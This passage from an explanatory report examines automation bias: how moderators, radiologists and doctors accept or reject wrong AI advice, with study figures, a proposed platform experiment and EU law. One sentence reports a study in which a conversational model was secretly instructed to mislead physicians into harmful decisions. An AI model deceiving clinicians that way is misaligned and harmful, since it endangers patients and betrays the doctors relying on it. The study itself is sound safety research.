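Experiments can answer questions that the Wikipedia data can't, because all participants review the same comments. For *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) recruited 480 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Each worker read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and guessed what share of people would call each comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges from "small minority" to "large majority". The benchmark for each comment was the opinion of 54 other crowdworkers.

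Some participants saw a model's answer beside the comment. The researchers deliberately picked many comments that the model got wrong, so it was right on 37.5% of the comments selected. They told participants that the model was "not entirely reliable" and paid a bonus for each correct answer.

Participants who didn't see the model's label matched it 43.2% of the time, compared with 53.5% for those who did, so seeing the label raised agreement by about 10 points. Those who saw the label were accurate 52.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did better on comments where the label was right and worse where it was wrong. They also took longer, 11.9 seconds per comment instead of 10.2.

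These averages put the error detection rate, the share of wrong labels that participants rejected, between 49% and 74%. Out of every 100 labels, 62.5 were wrong and participants followed 53.5. If they followed all 37.5 right labels, they followed only 16 wrong ones, which gives the 74% figure. The 49% figure assumes that they gave the correct answer whenever they rejected a wrong label. They would then have followed about 22 right labels and 32 wrong ones, the most wrong labels they could have followed and still been right 52.5% of the time. By the same calculation, the answers of participants who never saw the labels differed from the wrong labels in 59% to 91% of cases.

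The detection rate is probably higher than it would be at work, as in other experiments with frequent errors. The model normally gets 86% of comments right on this task, and about one in ten ordinary comments is toxic, compared with half of those in the experiment.

Highlighting the words behind the model's label didn't help people use the label better. When participants saw highlights but no label, they underestimated toxicity more often (35.3% of answers, up from 27.6%) and overestimated it less often (13.3%, down from 17.9%). Carton and colleagues think that people focused on the highlighted words and neglected the rest of the comment. On a platform, this could lead to omission errors, because moderators may miss a threat that the model fails to highlight.

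Explanations in full sentences may be more useful. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave crowdworkers short statements of the stereotype that a post implied, in an experiment with over 450 participants. Statements written by experts improved performance on subtle toxic posts by 7.2%, compared with only 2.4% for statements written by a language model. The model sometimes missed the veiled prejudice, and then its statement was unhelpful or even harmful. These percentages measure how well people recognised toxic posts, so they don't show how often people rejected wrong statements.

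### Deciding in advance when to trust a classifier

A moderator can also use a model without reading its prediction for every post. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to write rules for when to trust a toxicity classifier. Each rule names a word, and the software reports a comment if it contains that word and the classifier predicts that it is toxic. Participants could search comments and see the classifier's predictions while choosing words for their rules. A comparison group wrote simple keyword rules without seeing predictions.

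The classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments. On new Wikipedia comments, the combined rules were more precise than either the classifier or simple keywords: a larger share of the comments they reported were toxic. On Reddit comments, where the classifier was much less accurate, the rules still improved on the classifier but not on simple keywords.

Participants deferred to the classifier when they chose rules. One common swear word makes a poor rule because people on Reddit often use it harmlessly. Between 55% and 59% of participants who saw the classifier's predictions chose it, but it wasn't among the ten most popular choices of those who saw no predictions. Some participants also saw a list of the words that the classifier relied on most, including this one. Their rules, taken together, were less precise on Reddit than simple keyword rules. A bad rule affects every comment that contains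 the word, rather than the single comment affected by a wrong label.

The experiment can't yield an error detection rate because nobody accepted or rejected individual labels. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that crowdworkers don't represent moderators, who know their own community's language. In support, they report that when they deployed a version of their model in a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments. Moderators who reject a whole system can be very good at detecting its errors, but an override log would end when the system was shut down.

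### Disputes between customers and shops

Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, studied a different kind of moderation, in which the reviewer decides whom to believe. They used 100 real disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review platform where users vote on whether a customer's complaint or the merchant's reply is more reasonable. Fifty participants each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. One group worked alone, and the other saw a suggestion with reasons, both of which they believed came from AI.

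The researchers also inserted phrases that might lend one party authority without adding evidence, such as "This is the platform's rule". Participants who worked alone showed five biases of this kind in favour of the more powerful party. The suggestions weakened or removed most of these biases but introduced a new one and strengthened another.

Simple deference to the suggestions would have reduced the bias much as more careful thinking would, because each suggestion supported the same party whether or not the dispute contained the extra phrase. Suppose a participant rates a dispute 3.0 without the phrase and 3.6 with it, where 5 is strong support for the merchant. If she moves both ratings halfway towards a suggestion equivalent to a 2, they become 2.5 and 2.8. The bias halves from 0.6 to 0.3, even though she has not examined the phrase any more critically.

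The researchers in fact wrote the suggestions themselves, using the votes and reasons of Dianping's users. This kept the quality of the suggestions steady, and it means the study tested how people respond to advice they attribute to AI, not what a language model would recommend. The advice always followed the majority vote, so the experiment was designed to show whether good suggestions reduce bias, not whether people reject bad ones. How often working moderators catch a wrong label from a language model is still unknown.

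### One video, 45 flags and two reviewers

*Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes how Meta moderated a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament. In May 2023, during a political crisis, a politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should be hanged. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, where users shared it about 20,000 times. Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times as a possible breach of its rules on violence and incitement. Two reviewers then looked at it, and only one found a violation. Meta's policy and subject experts decided that the video broke no rule, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed.

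Suppose we count the flags as a recommendation to remove the video. The same two decisions then produce either a missed error or a false alarm, depending on which reviewer's answer we treat as correct. If we use the answer of the reviewer who found no violation, the flags were wrong and her colleague missed the error. If we use her colleague's answer, the flags were right and she wrongly overrode them.

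The experts' answer is a better benchmark, and it supports the decision to leave the video up. But it doesn't show that the other reviewer deferred to the flags. He may have taken the call for hangings literally, and might have done so even if no software had flagged the video. The count of 45 flags adds little, because one system may flag the same video repeatedly as it spreads, and those flags aren't independent evidence.

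This was an unusually difficult case, but disagreement also affects everyday moderation. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes jury learning, a system that lets moderators choose whose opinions a toxicity model learns from. In a test, their choices changed 14% of the decisions about what was toxic. If 10% of a platform's labels are wrong by one jury's standards, replacing that jury could change more decisions than there were errors. A platform should therefore settle its panel and its written rule before it calculates a detection rate.

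### What EU disclosures reveal

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires most platforms to publish how many complaints they received about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they reversed. They must also report how accurate their automated tools are. When a platform restricts a post, it must tell the author why, and whether it used automation to find the post or to make the decision.

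These disclosures can show that a platform corrects some of its mistakes, and a sudden rise in reversals may indicate that a new classifier is performing badly. But the reversals can include removals that no person reviewed before the complaint. Suppose a platform reverses 3,000 decisions in six months, and software alone had made 2,500 of them. Those 2,500 provide no evidence of whether moderators defer to scores, and even the other 500 are subject to the biases of appeals described earlier.

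A statement that software found a post and a person decided to remove it is closer to what a researcher needs, but it covers only removals. If a moderator rejects a flag and leaves the post up, the platform has restricted nothing and owes the author no explanation. The disclosures therefore omit the total number of flagged cases, as DWP's figures on benefit advances do, so researchers can't use them to calculate even an agreement rate.

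Calculating a deference rate would also require knowing how many of the removed posts moderators would have taken down without a flag. The accuracy figures for automated tools don't help either, because they measure the software's errors, not how moderators responded to them.

### A test that a platform could run

Few independent field studies have measured how scores affect moderators at large commercial platforms. TeBlunthuis and colleagues could do their study because Wikipedia publishes its edit history and much of the information about its flags. Outside researchers can't normally see a commercial platform's queue or change what its moderators see, so the platform would have to run such a study itself.

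It could begin with posts that score slightly below its cutoff for review, which moderators would normally see only if a user reported them. The platform divides 3,000 of these posts at random into three equal groups. It leaves the first group alone, sends the second to moderators without a label, and sends the third with the label "remove", as if the cutoff had been a little lower. Moderators receive the last two groups mixed with user reports and randomly chosen posts, so an unlabelled post gives no hint that the software selected it. Three policy experts then judge the 2,000 reviewed posts without seeing the labels or the moderators' decisions. The results might be:

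| | All posts removed | Rule-breaking posts removed | Permitted posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone unless reported | 60 of 1,000 | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Reviewed without a label | 240 of 1,000 | 195 of 300 | 45 of 700 |
| Reviewed with the label "remove" | 310 of 1,000 | 225 of 300 | 85 of 700 |

Sending posts to moderators adds 18 percentage points to the removal rate, and showing them the label adds another 7 (95% interval about 3 to 11). Only the second increase measures deference. Moderators leave up 615 of the 700 wrongly labeled posts, an error detection rate of 88%, but they would have left up about 655 without the label. The label leads to 30 more correct removals and 40 more wrongful ones. Whether showing it is worthwhile depends on how the platform weighs leaving a threat up against removing a harmless post.

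If each expert spends two minutes on a post, the benchmark takes 200 hours of work, which is little for a large platform. Posts in the second and third groups get a review they would not otherwise have had, but their authors can appeal as usual. The platform would still send every post above the cutoff to moderators, but would hide the label on a random half.

Wrong "keep" labels need a separate test because so few low-scoring posts break the rules that moderators would have to read thousands to find enough violations. As in the bank's test with closed files, the platform could mix 200 known violations from old cases into the queue, with half of them labelled "keep". Comparing the two halves would show how many violations moderators miss because of the label.

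Moderators should work to their normal targets during the test, since someone with three minutes for a post may catch errors she would miss in ten seconds. The platform could also relax the targets for a random half of shifts. If moderators rejected many more wrong labels on those shifts, the platform would know that they had been following the labels mainly because they lacked time.

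## How clinical decisions differ

Medical researchers can show a radiologist an old scan with a confirmed diagnosis and a wrong computer rating, then see whether she accepts the rating, without harming any patient. Such experiments have measured how trained professionals respond to wrong advice, which banks, benefits offices and platforms have seldom done. The results vary a great deal even within medicine, so they may not apply to lending, benefits or content moderation.

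### Wrong ratings on scans

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

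| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who gave the correct category must have rejected the wrong suggestion, so the last column is a minimum for the error detection rate. The true rate could be higher, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category also counts as incorrect.

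The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised accuracy. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly with no suggestion, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, not 37.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked at 20 scans of the brain's arteries, once with AI findings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in the artery wall. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

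The two studies therefore conflict on whether long experience protects a reader completely. The study suggesting that it does had nine readers in three groups, so that result probably comes from about three people and is weak evidence that experts are immune.

Doctors in ordinary practice may reject wrong advice more often than Dratsch's radiologists did. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an earlier study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. The error led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

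Doctors can also be good at telling right advice from wrong. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments in which clinicians diagnosed an ear image, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. They disagreed with the AI 499 times and switched to its diagnosis 395 times, and 379 of the switches were correct. The published counts imply that they accepted at least 84% of the right advice that contradicted them, but gave up a correct diagnosis in only about 30% of the disputes where the AI was wrong. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, lay people who were given no explanations for the advice accepted it almost equally often whether it was right or wrong.

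When they disagreed with the AI, professors of otology switched to its answer less often than senior residents did (66% of disputes against 84%). The professors were not clearly more accurate when they rejected the AI, since they were right in 11 of 26 such disputes and senior residents in 14 of 30.

In the same study, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer, but in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis. Deference can't explain those 33 changes. Some people change their minds whenever they get a second look, so a simple count of correct answers changed to wrong ones can be a misleading measure of deference.

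### Radiologists who used AI too little

In a 2023 paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how professional radiologists combined their own reading with an AI's predicted probabilities. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists showed "automation neglect", meaning they gave the predictions too little weight.

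Economists often express that weight as a power, *b*, in a rule for updating odds:

new odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 6. With *b* = 1, she reaches odds of 6 to 4, or 60%. With *b* = 0.5, she multiplies her odds by only about 2.4 and reaches 38%, so she may miss a case of pneumonia.

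The same radiologist can still follow a wrong prediction. If the AI's prediction for a healthy patient seems to multiply the odds of disease by 36, giving it half weight raises the radiologist's estimate of the probability of disease from 20% to 60%. Neglect refers to the average weight she gives the AI, whereas Dratsch and colleagues measured the AI's effect in cases where any weight did harm. Both results can be true, and a bank's loan officers may likewise give its score too little weight overall and still miss most of its errors.

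The weight clinicians give a tool may also change as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

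Whether that was an improvement depends on how many of the AI's positive findings were wrong. If 12% were wrong throughout, the radiologists might have stopped rejecting correct findings while still catching every error. If 25% were wrong, they were catching fewer than half of the errors by the second year. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality figures could miss the harm from unnecessary blood thinners.

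Agreement also varied widely between radiologists, from some who rejected half of the positive findings to others who accepted nearly all of them, so even an accurate average would be a poor guide to any one doctor's behavior. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled over the period, and the heavier workload may explain some of the growing agreement.

### Doctors and wrong advice from a language model

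Language models give reasons along with their answers, which can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using such models and criticising their output. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the rest could consult recommendations to which the researchers had deliberately added errors in three of the six cases.

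Doctors who were offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors offered the flawed advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

Those averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the unadjusted gap in first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points, and doctors offered wrong advice still got about 62% of those diagnoses right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, the gap among them was about 41 points.

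The trial had no group without advice, so the gap includes any benefit that the other doctors got from correct recommendations. Unless those recommendations were useless, the damage compared with working alone must be smaller than the gap. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that trained doctors remained vulnerable, but not that the training failed.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, generated by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

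That rating is a second score. It works if the other models detect the mistake, and they probably detect deliberate errors more easily than errors that all language models tend to make. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the traffic light.

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* that most of 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision when a model had secret instructions to mislead them. But resisting manipulation is a different task from catching an ordinary error.

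In practice most of a model's answers may be right, and its mistakes are its own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer exam-style questions, first alone and then with the answer of a system called CORA, which cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The published counts for their 736 decisions give the following breakdown:

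| | First answer right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 473 | 577 |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 48 | 31 |
| All (736 decisions) | 521 | 608 |

The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, but their accuracy fell from 52% to 34% in the decisions where CORA was wrong. If their habits stayed the same, CORA would improve their overall accuracy until about 47% of its answers were wrong. CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians were still less accurate than CORA alone.

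The physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when CORA's citations seemed to support a wrong one. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer before giving their own final answer. When they had first been right and CORA was wrong, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety risk, which is plausible, but they did not randomise the citations. A wrong answer that seems well supported may also be more believable for other reasons, and a physician who is already wavering may read the sources more generously. Rating every source may also have made the physicians more careful than they would be in a busy clinic.

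### How the settings compare

Most of these studies concern diagnosis, where clinicians judge something that is already true or false. Some clinical decisions are more like those in lending or child protection, so triage and psychiatry have their own column in the table. Triage staff decide which patients need care first, and psychiatrists may have to judge whether someone will attempt suicide.

| | Diagnosis | Triage and psychiatry | Lending | Benefits and child protection | Moderation |
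|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What establishes the truth | Biopsy, further tests, follow-up | Later events, which care may change | Repayment | Documents for claims; later harm for children | A written rule, applied by experts |
| Follow-up after a "no" | Often possible | Partial | Rare for refused applicants | Rare for refused claims; hospital records can cover all reported children | Possible if the platform keeps the post |
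| Time per case | About 9 minutes per written case in one trial | Often minutes in triage, longer in psychiatry | About 5 minutes in Colombian committees, a 30-minute call in Zhejiang | Often under 5 minutes in Polish job centres, about 12 in a Colorado team | Often seconds |
| Training before the tool | Years, with formal qualifications | Years, with formal qualifications | Varies, often on the job | Varies | Usually the platform's own rules |
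| Who bears the cost of an error | The patient, and sometimes the doctor through liability | The patient, sometimes other people | The lender for defaults, the applicant for refusals | Claimants, children, families or taxpayers | The author, or people the post harms |
| Whether people scored can adapt | Hardly, on a scan | Yes, in what they report | Yes, in how they borrow and apply | Yes, in what they disclose | Yes, by rewording posts |

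The most important difference for measurement is that patients can be followed up even after a clear reading. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) took old mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital and used two years of follow-up to determine which women had cancer. A woman whose first reading was clear can still appear in the records with cancer a year later, but a lender has no comparable record showing whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

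Medical follow-up is incomplete too. Doctors usually take a biopsy only if something looks suspicious, and a slow-growing cancer may not appear within two years. This is a milder form of the selective labels problem. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also chose equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. Cancer is rare in ordinary screening, so detection rates from such a set may not apply there, even in the same hospital.

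Better feedback doesn't guarantee that doctors will learn from it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave the treatment and saw results showing that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn from this evidence against the AI. Learning from outcomes is harder for loan officers, because repayment takes months or years.

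Doctors don't always have much time either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases and spent about 9 minutes on each. Those with a language model spent 519 seconds per case and those without it spent 565, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to the model raised the median score only from 74% to 76%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. This suggests that years of training don't ensure that people use good advice.

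Measurements can go out of date faster when people adapt to the algorithm. Fraudsters learn which claims a benefits model flags, and users change the spelling of a slur to evade a classifier. The share of wrong scores can then rise quickly, and a detection rate measured on last year's errors may not hold for this year's. Tumours don't change their appearance in response to new software, though a new scanner can still make the software less accurate.

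Triage and psychiatry share several of these problems. If a triage score predicts that a patient will collapse and nurses treat him at once, his recovery makes the score look wrong, just as a successful investigation does in child protection. A psychiatric patient may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid a hospital stay, or exaggerate them to be admitted. Findings from mammography studies probably apply no better to these decisions than to loans.

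### When deference becomes a legal question

European law makes a score's influence on a lender legally important. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet payment commitments and passes it to banks. If only the bank's final answer counted as the decision, a bank employee's involvement might keep the score outside Article 22.

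The EU Court of Justice closed much of that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's statement that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The EU court was also concerned that applicants would otherwise lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

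A high refusal rate shows that lenders usually agree with low scores, but it doesn't show how often they defer to them. Suppose two banks each refuse 96 of 100 applicants with low scores, so that the description before the court, refusal in almost all cases, fits both. Without the score, the first bank would have refused 90 of them based on the rest of their files, and the second only 40. Deference therefore accounts for 6 refusals at the first bank and 56 at the second.

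A bank that has little information besides the score probably relies on it, so the court's inference may have been sound in that case. But it is still unclear how to interpret "draws strongly" in practice, according to Mondaq. A bank could provide good evidence of how much its officers rely on the score by hiding it from them for a random set of applications. The judgment does not depend on whether officers catch wrong scores, so Article 22 may cover a bank that follows an excellent score but not one whose officers often override it badly.

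Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, remaining aware of automation bias and being able to override them. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

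The Act's high-risk list also includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits and systems for emergency triage. European Outdoor Group's *AI Omnibus Act enters into force* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices. Even then, a bank could satisfy a duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias without knowing how many wrong scores its reviewers catch. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of relevant training, but the planted errors still misled some of them.

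Ordinary content moderation is not on that list. The Digital Services Act instead requires platforms to put qualified staff in charge of decisions on complaints and forbids them to decide complaints solely by automated means. Software may therefore remove a post without human review, and a human must be involved only if someone complains. The rule does not limit how much the reviewer may defer to the original score.

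Medicine relies more on professional liability. The details differ between countries, but courts usually ask whether a doctor met the standard of a competent colleague. A doctor may meet that standard despite following a wrong score, if the error was hard to see, and may fail it by overriding a correct one. Liability can therefore encourage doctors to check scores carefully, but fear of blame can also make them follow advice they doubt. An injured patient has a reason to ask what went wrong, whereas a borrower refused because of a wrong score may never learn of the error.

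Device regulation adds a check before a tool reaches doctors, because the manufacturer generally has to give evidence that it is safe and works for its stated purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the tool that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied. But approval does not establish how often radiologists should agree with the tool, and their rejection of its positive findings still fell by more than half.

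### Which clinical findings carry over

Wrong advice can lower accuracy, and this probably applies to decisions about loans, claims and posts too. The aneurysm study and the study of CORA both found this effect by comparing people's answers with and without advice, and Maryland judges also followed miscalculated recommendations. The effect isn't specific to medicine, since anyone who gives advice some weight will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

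A lender can't assume that its officers will defer to wrong scores as often as clinicians defer to wrong suggestions. A lender with 5,000 wrong scores a year would expect about 2,700 uncorrected errors if its officers resembled Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, who correctly rated 45.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. It would expect 1,250 if they resembled the clinicians in the heart-tracing study, who accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses. Neither estimate accounts for how hard the lender's errors are to see.

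The benefit of experience is also uncertain outside medicine. An experienced radiologist may have learned from thousands of cases in which later tests confirmed or corrected her reading, whereas an equally experienced loan officer has learned only from the loans she approved. Experience made little difference to how closely Allegheny's call screeners followed the score.

A bank might copy the traffic light from the nudge trial by using a second model to check the first. That could catch a mistake in the first model's calculation. But if both models took the caterer's income from the same faulty record, they would produce the same wrong score, and the green light would give her loan officer another reason to accept it.
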